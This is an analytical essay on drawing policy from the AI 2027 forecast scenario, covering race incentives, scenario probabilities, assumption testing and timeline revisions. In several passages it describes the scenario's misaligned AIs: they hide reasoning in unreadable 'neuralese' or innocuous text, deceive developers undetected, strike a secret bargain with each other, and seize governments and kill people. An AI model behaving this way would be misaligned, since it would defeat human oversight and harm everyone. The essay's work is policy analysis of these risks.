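A government could go further and spread the technology across countries. In the published slowdown, the President instead gives one company half of the world's AI compute. Kokotajlo's current proposal would have companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. He told Lawfare's podcast that even competing companies are "a monopoly waiting to happen" if they are all in one country, because its government could take them over. In Axios' *First look* (2026), the group recommends a verified slowdown in which companies in multiple countries develop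 AI slowly and safely. But more countries would then have to keep any agreement to stop, which makes it harder to solve the problem Harms raised, of people moving their models to wherever the rules are weakest.

The last omission is lasting unilateral restraint, in which the United States does what it thinks is safe and hopes that China will follow. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's podcast that this possibility was "not even on this table of options" in AI 2040. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does slow down alone, but only for a few months. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but rushes ahead because it can't stop without falling further behind.

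The authors assume China would respond that way. A commenter on Sergey's post argued the opposite, that speeding up pushes a rival to speed up and slowing down gives it room to slow down too. Sergey wanted the team to write the ending in which America slows down and China wins. It would be useful to write both that ending and one in which China also slows down, since they differ mainly in how China responds.

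### Whether the word "race" settles the question

The bad ending's title, "Race", suggests a contest that somebody can win. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) distinguishes the claim that people are building AI as fast as they can from the claim that going fast is in their own interest. She gives the example of chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, several cities might hurry to pull in wooden horses without knowing whether they contain treasure or enemy soldiers, but a city has no reason to want the biggest horse just because a rival is pulling one in.

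This matters because people use the second claim to justify imposing large risks on others. They also use it to justify giving up on coordination, because they assume their rivals will never stop. In an earlier essay for Time, Grace listed some of the facts that determine whether rushing makes sense, including how much the danger rises when another party speeds up and how bad it is to come second.

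An invented example shows how these facts can change the answer, even if the rival is certain to race. In it, getting a controllable superintelligence first is worth 100 to a country, and nobody gets anything if people lose control. If only the rival races, the rival wins and the chance of losing control is 30 percent. If both race, they are equally likely to win, but they cut more corners and the chance of losing control rises to 60 percent.

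| Value of coming second | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 × (100 + 20) / 2 = 24 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
| 50 | 0.4 × (100 + 50) / 2 = 30 | 0.7 × 50 = 35 |

The country should race if second place is worth 20, but if it is worth 50, the country does better by holding back, even for purely selfish reasons. Calling the situation a race hides the fact that the choice depends on how much second place is worth.

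How bad it would be to come second depends partly on whether the lead lasts. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing assumes AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of an edge to dominate the world. Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that the clearest races have been for military technologies in wartime. America's nuclear monopoly was brief, but it lasted long enough to end a war. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks quickly and that, short of a war of conquest, the contest has no finish line. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what good it does to reach AGI a year or two before everyone else catches up. In AI 2027, a lead of a few months matters because a fast takeoff can turn it into an overwhelming military advantage, so readers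 who doubt the takeoff also have reason to doubt the race.

Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticize AI 2040, goes further than Grace and questions whether the two countries will race at all, though he doesn't claim to know that they won't. He expects AI to disrupt politics in both countries well before superintelligence. Republicans and Democrats will each fear that the other side will use AI against them, and Chinese leaders care a great deal about stability, so both governments may become cautious. He argues that treating a race as the default makes cooperation seem naive and could help bring the race about.

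The counterargument is that rival states have incentives to race. Kokotajlo told Patel that America can't just slow down alone and let China take the lead, which would also be terrible, but that it can't race flat out without losing control of its AIs. A government that believes its own AI is safe, or that fears domination more than an accident, may race even if Grace is right about the dangers. Her argument is about what would be wise, so a forecast that leaders will act unwisely doesn't refute it. The race ending closely resembles her Trojan horse, since both countries bring in the AI that destroys them.

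The story gives less support to the idea that China would never stop. In both endings Beijing wants a slowdown and doesn't get one, but in both it has reason to think it is losing. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind. In the slowdown ending, the two countries' AIs are about equally capable in December 2027, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute, so China expects to fall behind. A country that expects to lose has more to gain from a pause than one that expects to win, so even if the story is right about Beijing, China might lose interest in limits once it had the advantage.

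## Decide whether branches convey probabilities

With its two endings, AI 2027 presents the committee's vote as one that could go either way. Readers can't tell how likely each result is, because AI 2027 is a branching narrative, a story with a few continuations and no probabilities attached to them. In a probability tree, the branches at each fork must cover everything that could happen, no two of them can happen together, and their probabilities must add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path then gives the chance of reaching its end.

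Describing the branches of a narrative in detail doesn't show how likely each one is. If a weather forecaster describes both a wet Saturday and a dry one, someone deciding whether to hire a tent still needs to know the chance of rain.

A second ending can make a story more misleading. Suppose readers take a single ending to mean near-certainty and two endings to mean even odds. If the authors think the race ending is 70 percent likely once the vote takes place, readers will be off by 20 points with two endings and by 30 with only the race ending. If the authors think it is 90 percent likely, readers will be off by 40 points with two endings and by 10 with one. On this simple assumption, the second ending helps only if the likelier result has less than a 75 percent chance.

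### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Imagining more futures can also make people's probabilities worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this in experiments for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which draws on almost twenty years of expert forecasts. Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were generally the better forecasters.

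Consultants who sell scenario planning promise that it will make clients less overconfident. Tetlock tried the technique on his experts with questions about the breakup of Canada and the Japanese economy, according to a post on Econlib (2006). The Canadian exercise, which Collins describes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, took place around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. When the experts were asked only whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into many narrower scenarios, which combined separatist election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The probabilities the experts gave these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes.

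Tetlock attributed this to vivid images and plausible plots, which make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The inflated numbers also made the forecasts less accurate because, as Econlib reports, the experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen. Foxes who specialized in the topic were affected most.

Stubbornness may have protected the hedgehogs. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow found that professional observers of world politics who had strong theories and liked firm explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. That habit is usually a weakness in a forecaster, but it helps when someone keeps proposing far-fetched scenarios. A fox who knows Canada well can think of a plausible route to almost any outcome.

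Collins suggests that the exercise may have had little value, since it confused the foxes and failed to open the minds of the hedgehogs. An official who willingly reads AI 2027 alongside several rival scenarios is probably more of a fox, and so is more likely to overestimate the probability of each one.

### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, had already offered an explanation for totals like these. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for A, the judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

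s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually increases its support. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, compare this to a coastline, whose measured length increases as the map gets more detailed. (There are exceptions. Listing only untypical examples can make a category seem less likely.)

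Suppose there are four possible futures, each with a support of 1. Someone judging the first compares it with "anything else", which would have a support of 3 if they listed the other futures separately. If they don't list them and "anything else" has a support of only 1.5, they give the first future a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40 percent. If they judge the other three the same way, the four probabilities add up to 160 percent. With only two futures, the probabilities always add up to 100 percent, because each is one future's support divided by the total support for both.

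Redelmeier and colleagues tested both predictions on doctors and medical students. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the chance of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 percent for dying in the hospital, 26 percent for dying later within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living more than ten years. These add up to 164 percent. They also gave the case to 149 medical students in Toronto, asking half for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and half for the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99 percent.

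The physicians might have assumed that nobody would ask about a prognosis unless it was fairly likely. But that assumption should have inflated the students' answers too, and the researchers had told the physicians that their colleagues were judging other prognoses.

Unpacking can also change what people do. In another test, 148 medical students read about a journalist with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the text gave sinusitis as an example of a possible diagnosis, 20 percent recommended a head scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32 percent did. Both versions described the same patient and said that many diagnoses were possible.

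The same thing could happen in a strategy office. In this invented example, four teams each estimate the chance that one particular future will arrive before the other three:

| Future | Judged separately | Rescaled to add up to 1 | Rescaled, with 0.20 kept for "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress levels off before AGI | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Countries agree to limit AI and keep to it | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
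| Developers lose control of an advanced AI | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The probabilities of different futures can correctly add up to more than 1 if the futures overlap, as when a country signs an agreement and later loses control of an AI. In the example, the question is which future arrives first, so they can't overlap and the extra 0.4 has to be an error. If each team plans with its own number, it will overstate the expected benefit of its program by 40 percent compared with figures rescaled to add up to 1.

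Dividing every number by 1.4 makes the estimates add up to 1 but may not make them accurate. When Tetlock's foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, they did not return to their original answers, and Collins reports that their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Rescaling also assumes all the numbers are inflated in the same proportion. If the third team had just read AI 2027 while the others had read a paragraph each, its estimate would probably need the largest cut.

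### Evidence that several scenarios help

People are often too sure of their forecasts and give ranges that are too narrow. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) suggests that scenarios may correct this. In that study, MBA students gave wider ranges for their forecasts of quantities such as profit margin and market share after they used scenarios. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) points out that the study had no control group, so something other than the scenarios could have caused the change.

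Schoemaker's finding and Tetlock's can both be right, because the same bias could produce both. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2029. After reading a detailed story in which it takes much longer, the analyst extends the range to 2040, which is probably an improvement. But if the same analyst separately estimates the chances of a dozen specific stories, each will seem a little too likely and the total will exceed 100 percent. Schoemaker similarly suggested that scenarios work by using some biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract others, such as overconfidence.

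The two biases cancel out only if they are about equally strong. A person who was badly overconfident may end up about right, while one who was well calibrated may become too unsure. That could be why the exercise hurt Tetlock's foxes, who were less overconfident to begin with.

Reading conflicting scenarios may not make people less confident in their forecasts. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two or none, then asked them to forecast things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one. However, the number and type of scenarios did affect people's subjective uncertainty, which Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished from confidence. Someone can feel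 surer of a forecast and still allow for a wide range of results, so a study that measures confidence can seem to disagree with one that measures uncertainty.

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts advising on real decisions. At workshops for American transportation agencies, executives and officials judged investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over a thirty-year horizon. Each expert worked through one scenario in a group, then heard how the investments had fared in the others. By the end, 55 percent of the 343 judgments in one study had changed, as had 69 percent of the 285 in another. But overall confidence hardly changed. In the second study, it averaged 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after. These studies had no control group either, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice.

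Experts' opinions of an investment rose if it was useful in the scenario they worked through and fell if it was not. This effect may matter more for strategy than any change in confidence. A reader of the slowdown ending could come to favor merging the American AI labs because the merger succeeds in that scenario, without asking how likely the scenario is.

### What readers can learn from the endings of AI 2027

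AI 2027 has two endings partly because its authors wanted to avoid seeming overconfident, and the second ending does show that they were unsure about the vote. The 6–4 count in both endings looks like a near tie, but the authors considered the race ending more plausible. Lifland agreed on AXRP that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points in the slowdown ending, so even a vote to slow down might well not turn out as it does there. He said that the authors had different exact probabilities for things going well, so there may be no single number that all of them would accept.

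The medical students' answers suggest why readers may not notice a larger problem. People who see only two possibilities tend to give them probabilities that add up to about 100 percent. A reader who gives the race ending 60 percent and the slowdown ending 40 will see nothing wrong with the total. But those probabilities apply only if the vote takes place, which first requires the theft, the single leading company, the misaligned AI and its discovery. Neither ending covers futures in which any of these is missing.

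Pairing a good ending with a bad one may also distort how readers see each. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues asked people to forecast product demand or the level of a stock index, assuming either a best-case or a worst-case scenario. Some people saw only that scenario, and others also saw its opposite. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, since the two describe separate possible worlds, but people who saw both made more extreme forecasts and felt more confident in them. If the effect carries over to AI 2027, the slowdown ending will look better next to human extinction than it would alone.

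### Turning the story into a tree

Adding probabilities to the branches of AI 2027 would take very little text. In the invented tree below, there is a 25 percent chance that events broadly like those in the story lead to a committee vote on whether to continue or slow down. The committee then has a 70 percent chance of voting to continue. AI takes over in 80 percent of the cases where the committee votes to continue and 40 percent of those where it votes to slow down.

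| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to continue, AI takes over | 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 14% |
| Vote to continue, no takeover | 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 3.5% |
| Vote to slow down, AI takes over | 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 3% |
| Vote to slow down, no takeover | 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 4.5% |
| None of these, because no such vote takes place | 1 − 0.25 | 75% |

The two published endings are examples of the first and fourth paths, which together have a probability of 18.5 percent. A reader who saw only the endings could easily think they covered nearly every possibility.

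The last branch may also contain dangerous futures. It includes those where AI progress stalls or several companies are level, but also ones where an AI deceives its developers and nobody notices in time to hold a vote. If AI takes over in a fifth of these cases, they add 15 percentage points to the 17 from the other branches, and nearly half of the total danger comes from futures the story doesn't cover. A policy that only affects how a committee votes wouldn't reduce that half.

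People tend to give a leftover category too little weight. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Doctors given a list of two diagnoses assigned an average of 50 percent to "none of the above". Doctors whose list named three more diagnoses assigned a total of 69 percent to those three and "none of the above". Naming some of the possibilities in the leftover branch before giving it a number can therefore help. Redelmeier and colleagues also advise comparing possibilities at similar levels of specificity, so the stalled future and the undetected takeover should each get about as much detail as the vote.

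The conditional probabilities in the tree, 80 percent if the committee continues and 40 percent if it slows down, are the most useful for choosing a policy. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend such forecasts. They argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a 20 percent chance of some event doesn't show whether a given action would change that chance. They suggest combining forecasting with scenario planning and asking how the outlook changes under different policies.

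Even a conditional forecast can exaggerate what a policy would achieve. A committee is more likely to slow down if the evidence against its AI is strong or its lead is large, and either could lower the danger whatever the committee did. Part of the gap between 80 and 40 percent may come from these circumstances rather than from the slowdown. An official considering a law that would force a slowdown needs an estimate of the chance of takeover if the law applied in every case, including those where the committee would have voted to continue.

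Sarma and colleagues also argue against spending much effort on assigning probabilities to branches. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the RAND report recommends treating AGI the same way, by concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. This makes sense for contingency plans, because a government can have many of them at once. It works less well for the choice between racing and slowing down, since a country that does one gives up much of the other, and the better choice may depend on whether the risk is nearer 5 percent or 50.

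Rough weights would be enough to tell those cases apart. Authors who disagree can each publish their own at the branch point. Readers can then replace any weight they doubt and see whether that changes which policy is better. The AI Futures Project did state some probabilities for its later scenario, AI 2040: Plan A.

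## Separate the assumptions a strategy depends on from illustrative detail

AI 2027 contains hundreds of claims about the future, too many to estimate the probability of each. A reader choosing a policy can skip most of them, because the best policy would be the same whether they are true or false. Finding the few that matter is difficult. Planners at RAND, an American research institute, worked on this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s for the US Army, which had been planning decades ahead mainly by extending current trends.

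### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies a plan. It calls an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption were false. Dewar's later book of the same title calls such assumptions load-bearing.

A plan can assume something valuable without depending on it. The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent a great deal preparing for it, but its plan would not have changed if it had to fight alone. The plan also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and this assumption was load-bearing because the plan would have been in serious trouble if they were not.

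An assumption is vulnerable if something that could plausibly happen within the plan's time frame would make it false. For assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners look for three things, which Dewar illustrates with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio:

- A signpost is an event that shows an assumption is failing or about to fail, such as a forecast of rain that morning.
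- A shaping action tries to make an assumption hold, or to make it fail if the planners would prefer that. If the car is unreliable, taking it to a mechanic is a shaping action.
- A hedging action prepares for an assumption to fail. Joining an auto club doesn't stop the car from breaking down, but it means that someone will come.

Dewar and colleagues also describe how the oil company Shell used a scenario this way. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Western European countries had informally agreed to limit Soviet gas to 35 percent of their market, and Shell's planners saw that better relations with Moscow could end the limit and bring prices down. They wrote a scenario in which this happened and listed politicians who might lead the change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. To hedge, Shell tried to cut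 the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. After oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

Shell's planners found a weak assumption in a plan and then wrote a story in which that assumption failed, whereas people who read AI 2027 for policy advice have to work back from the story to the assumptions.

The assumptions that matter may be ones the plan doesn't state. RAND found 23 assumptions in the Army's plan, 15 of them explicit. Dewar and colleagues published a sample of nine and decided on reflection that only the unstated ones in that sample were arguably load-bearing. To find unstated assumptions, they recommend looking at each choice in a plan and asking what would have to be true of the world for that choice to be right.

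To find out what might change, they also asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after a thirty-year sleep and having to describe the Army's proper role in the new world. Before answering, each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about that world. An official could do the same for AI by writing down ten questions about 2035 whose answers would help decide between racing and slowing down. The list would probably include "Can people still read what the leading AIs are thinking?" but not "Did the AIs use a bioweapon?"

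### The negation test

An assumption is load-bearing only for a particular plan, and AI 2027 isn't a plan. The reader therefore has to supply a policy before testing anything:

1. Write the policy in one sentence.
2. Replace one element of the story with a plausible alternative.
3. Rerun the story from that point, changing whatever else would change as a result.
4. Ask whether the policy still looks like the right one.

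The table below applies the test to three policies: merging the leading American labs into one national project that stays ahead of China, as in the slowdown ending; funding more alignment research; and spending heavily to guard model weights against foreign spies. "Changes" means a sensible government would drop or redesign the policy, and "weaker" and "stronger" refer to the case for it. The entries are judgments, and another reader might fill in some of them differently.

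| Element of AI 2027 | Alternative | Merge the labs | Fund alignment research | Guard the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff lasts nine months | Almost four years | Changes | Same | Weaker |
| OpenBrain is two months ahead of China | Two years ahead | Changes | Same | Stronger |
| OpenBrain is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | Several companies are level | Changes | Same | Same |
| Misalignment is hard to detect | Developers find and correct it early | Weaker | Weaker | Same |
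| Everyone else's defenses stay weak | Defenses improve as fast as attacks | Changes | Same | Weaker |
| China steals Agent-2 | China never tries | Weaker | Same | Changes |
| The committee votes in October 2027 | March 2028 | Same | Same | Same |
| The company's name is OpenBrain | It is a real company | Same | Same | Same |
| The AI kills people with a bioweapon | With drones | Same | Same | Same |
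| A treaty replaces both countries' AIs with Consensus-1 | The two AIs divide the world between them | Same | Same | Same |

The alternative assumption about takeoff is the slow end of Kokotajlo and colleagues' fivefold range, where nine months becomes 45. A two-month lead would then cover about 4 percent of the takeoff instead of 22 percent, so it would be worth much less. There would also be time to pass laws and negotiate before anyone needed an emergency merger.

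Whether a detail matters depends on the policy, as the weight theft shows. If China never tried to steal Agent-2, there would be little reason to spend heavily on preventing theft. But Agent-4 would still be misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it, so the case for alignment research would be unaffected. The theft matters to the merger only through its effect on OpenBrain's lead. The alternative scenario also has to remove the threat, rather than just the damage. If Chinese spies try and fail because security is good, the policy has worked, so the failed theft is no argument against it.

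The bioweapon doesn't affect these three policies, but it would matter for a fourth, spending on air filters and virus detection. Moving the vote by five months wouldn't matter, but moving AGI by a decade might.

Testing one element at a time can hide what a policy depends on when it has two separate justifications. For example, outside inspectors at the leading labs might catch a misaligned AI or executives planning to seize power. If either danger disappeared, the inspectors would still be useful against the other. A reader who tested the dangers separately would conclude that the policy depended on neither, even though it would lose most of its purpose if both were absent. Listing a policy's separate justifications and removing them together is therefore worthwhile.

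### What to do about an assumption that matters

The difficulty of detecting misalignment is a good example because AI 2027 identifies much of what that difficulty depends on. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers stop making their AI write out its reasoning in words. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself, each of which could carry over 1,000 times more information than a written word. People can't read this "neuralese". AI 2027, published in 2025, says no leading company was then known to have used it in its best models. It adds that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly faithful English.

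Planners usually want the load-bearing assumptions of a warning such as AI 2027 to fail, whereas they usually want those of a plan to hold. For AI 2027, the shaping action would be a rule that leading companies keep their models' reasoning readable.

A signpost is harder to choose. AI 2027 describes two other ways for the reasoning to become unreliable. AIs might learn an efficient artificial language, or companies might train the written reasoning to look good, which would teach the AIs to hide things in harmless-looking text. Watching only for neuralese would miss both. Dewar and colleagues also want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, but a company can keep the design of an internal model secret. The government would probably need to make companies report design changes before it could use them as a signpost.

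Planners could hedge by vetting outside alignment researchers in advance, so that the researchers could start work as soon as a lab found signs of trouble. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking whether there will be warning that an assumption has failed, and whether it will leave enough time to act. If not, planners should consider acting now. In the story, OpenBrain's employees have two months to get security clearances. At Agent-4's speed, OpenBrain would make more than eight years' worth of algorithmic progress in that time, so vetting researchers after the warning would be too late.

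### Defenders who stand still

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, leaves aside the question of when superintelligence will arrive. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves, even though the scenario's graphics show cancer and aging cured by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

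Buterin starts with the bioweapon. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate notice of infection by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut the spread by a factor of 18. If each sick person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. Even imperfect defenses could deter an attack, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk one that could partly fail.

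The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works equally well alongside the others. A superintelligence would try to design a disease that got around these measures. Buterin admits that his argument doesn't cover insect-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Harms, giving a personal view in the commentary that MIRI published, thinks the AI wouldn't need a bioweapon, because it could domesticate people, instruct them to kill themselves or kill them with ordinary robots. So showing that the bioweapon would fail isn't enough to show that people would survive.

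Buterin's broader argument is stronger because it concerns defenders in general. He says that defense can work only under three conditions:

- Some of those who run physical security must be independent of the leading AI.
- The leading AI must be unable to hack all of their defenses at once.
- It must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin is optimistic about defending against hacking. An attacker with a superhuman bug-finder has an advantage at first, but once software makers have similar tools, they can find the bugs before releasing their code. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree, since a footnote of theirs cites a theoretical paper as predicting that better AI will eventually favor cyberdefense. To guard against persuasion, Buterin suggests that people use their own AIs to check what a more powerful AI tells them. In the short term, it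 might be enough for politicians, civil servants and a few others to have these AIs.

The race ending fails the independence condition because the American and Chinese AIs make a secret bargain. By 2030 their joint successor has captured governments and the media. The second-strongest AI is on the same side as the strongest, so it doesn't install filters in anyone's buildings. The ending therefore depends more on the absence of any strong, independent defender than on weak technology. Buterin thinks the existence of such a defender depends on choices people make over the next few years, such as whether governments all buy their security systems from one company.

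Despite his critique, he still favors many policies, including alignment research, slowing down superintelligence and making labs more open about their work. But he thinks it becomes riskier to race China, to oppose openly available AI models, or to rely on one dominant AI that its makers believe is aligned. If that AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody would be strong enough to resist it. This directly challenges the slowdown ending, in which the President gives one company half of the world's AI compute.

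Spreading the technology more widely also depends on an assumption, that defenders can keep up with everyone who gets access. In July 2027, the fictional government believes that terrorists with the weights of Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. Defenders would need filters and sensors in place before a model like that became openly available. Buterin accepts that many of his countermeasures would be hard to deploy quickly in today's world, and that his arguments get stronger the later superintelligence arrives. The case for spreading AI is therefore much weaker if takeoff is fast and starts soon.

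### One leading company or several

Harms objects to combining the leading American companies into OpenBrain. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together in April 2025, Harms writes, so it is "very wrong" to give one of them a lead of three months or more. Companies catch up because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and because of spying. AI 2027 expected the gaps to widen, because the company with the best AI can use it to make the next one faster.

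One author replied that the team's wargames do not combine the companies. The author agreed that the race now looked closer, but still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess, because even if the companies were level in 2025, one could well be a couple of months ahead a few years later.

If the story had three equally advanced companies, a committee that oversees only one could vote to stop that company from using its AI, but the other two would carry on. A government that wanted a slowdown would need an industry-wide rule in place before the crisis. There would also be no obvious company to merge the others into, though the merger might still happen for a different reason. Harms thinks China could be level or even ahead by August 2027 if it combines its efforts while American labs compete, and that this could push the White House to make the labs work together.

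The author's reply therefore doesn't settle which policy to choose. If it is plausible that one company will lead and also plausible that several will be level, an overseer for one company is a poor choice. An industry-wide rule is better because it works in both cases, and funding alignment research also makes sense in both.

Harms calls most of the disagreements quibbles and says none of them changes the big picture, which is that the world is heading for catastrophe and should slow down. Harms is right about the general aim, but the objection to OpenBrain matters more than Harms suggests, because it affects whom a slowdown would have to bind.

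### Arguing over the wrong details

Much of the argument about AI 2027 concerns details that wouldn't affect any major policy, even if the objections are correct. Harms questions the date of Agent-4, whether most robots will look like people, and whether insect-sized drones are as hard to build as AI 2027 claims. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a detailed critique, prompted a comment that the story would make sense if OpenBrain were a company other than OpenAI.

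People who defend AI 2027 can also mistake accurate details for evidence that its strategic assumptions are right. If the Pentagon signs a contract like OpenBrain's, or factories start making humanoid robots on schedule, AI 2027 deserves credit for the prediction. But it doesn't follow that misalignment will be hard to detect or that a two-month lead will be decisive.

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* offers a more useful criticism by identifying two assumptions behind the arms race: that a tiny lead before takeoff becomes a huge one, and that superior AI gives one country a decisive advantage over all the others. If either is false, the case for racing is much weaker.

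The review also disputes how OpenBrain divides its chips between running copies of its AI and testing new ideas. Takeoff speed depends partly on this technical detail. The reviewer thinks labs are short of chips for experiments rather than short of programmers. On this view, automated coders would make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast, compared with 4 times as fast in the story. Anyone who accepts the lower figures should expect a slower takeoff, and so be less willing to merge the labs. Before dismissing a detail, a reader should check whether any assumption behind the strategy depends on it.

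Small errors can also be evidence of how reliable the authors are. If most of their checkable predictions failed, readers should trust them less about things nobody can check yet, such as how a superintelligence would behave. That is a reason to have less confidence in the whole forecast, but a government can't tell from it which policies to change.

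## Check the strategy against revised timelines

Moving the committee's vote by five months would not change any of the three policies, but Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts by years. Through 2025 both came to expect AGI later, and in January 2026 the Guardian ran a headline saying that an expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The forecasts then moved earlier again, and in November 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that the intelligence explosion, its term for AI rapidly improving AI, looked likely to happen in 2027 after all. Anyone who took a strategy from AI 2027 has to decide whether either change calls for a new strategy.

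### The forecasts by milestone

The group forecasts several milestones that are easy to mix up. The superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher come from AI 2027. The automated coder is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

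| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | Not stated | 2030 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | Not stated |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
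| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers compared the modal year in the scenario's title with a later median, as the AI Futures Project complained in January 2026. That comparison makes the AGI forecast appear to have moved three and a half years later, from 2027 to December 2030, when Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half.

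The forecasts since August 2026 also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group had not settled whether to allow for governments slowing AI development, so part of the change since April could come from the new assumption. The latest dates are not predictions of what will happen if the government acts.

### What titotal found wrong with the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the code behind the superhuman coder forecast. The simpler of the forecast's two methods uses time horizons, METR's measure of the longest tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In early 2025 the horizon for 80 percent reliability was about 15 minutes. The model extends the trend until the horizon reaches ten years, Lifland's estimate of what a superhuman coder would need.

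The forecasters gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take about 4.1 and 3.6, and infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in under four years, whatever the starting horizon. An AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks in 2025 would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The forecasters gave no range for the 10 percent figure, although the result depended heavily on it.

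titotal also ran the model backward. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. The second method described a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses instead. A graph that the team had shared in public did not come from the model at all.

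The data could not have settled the matter anyway. titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to the 11 available points, and both matched them about equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

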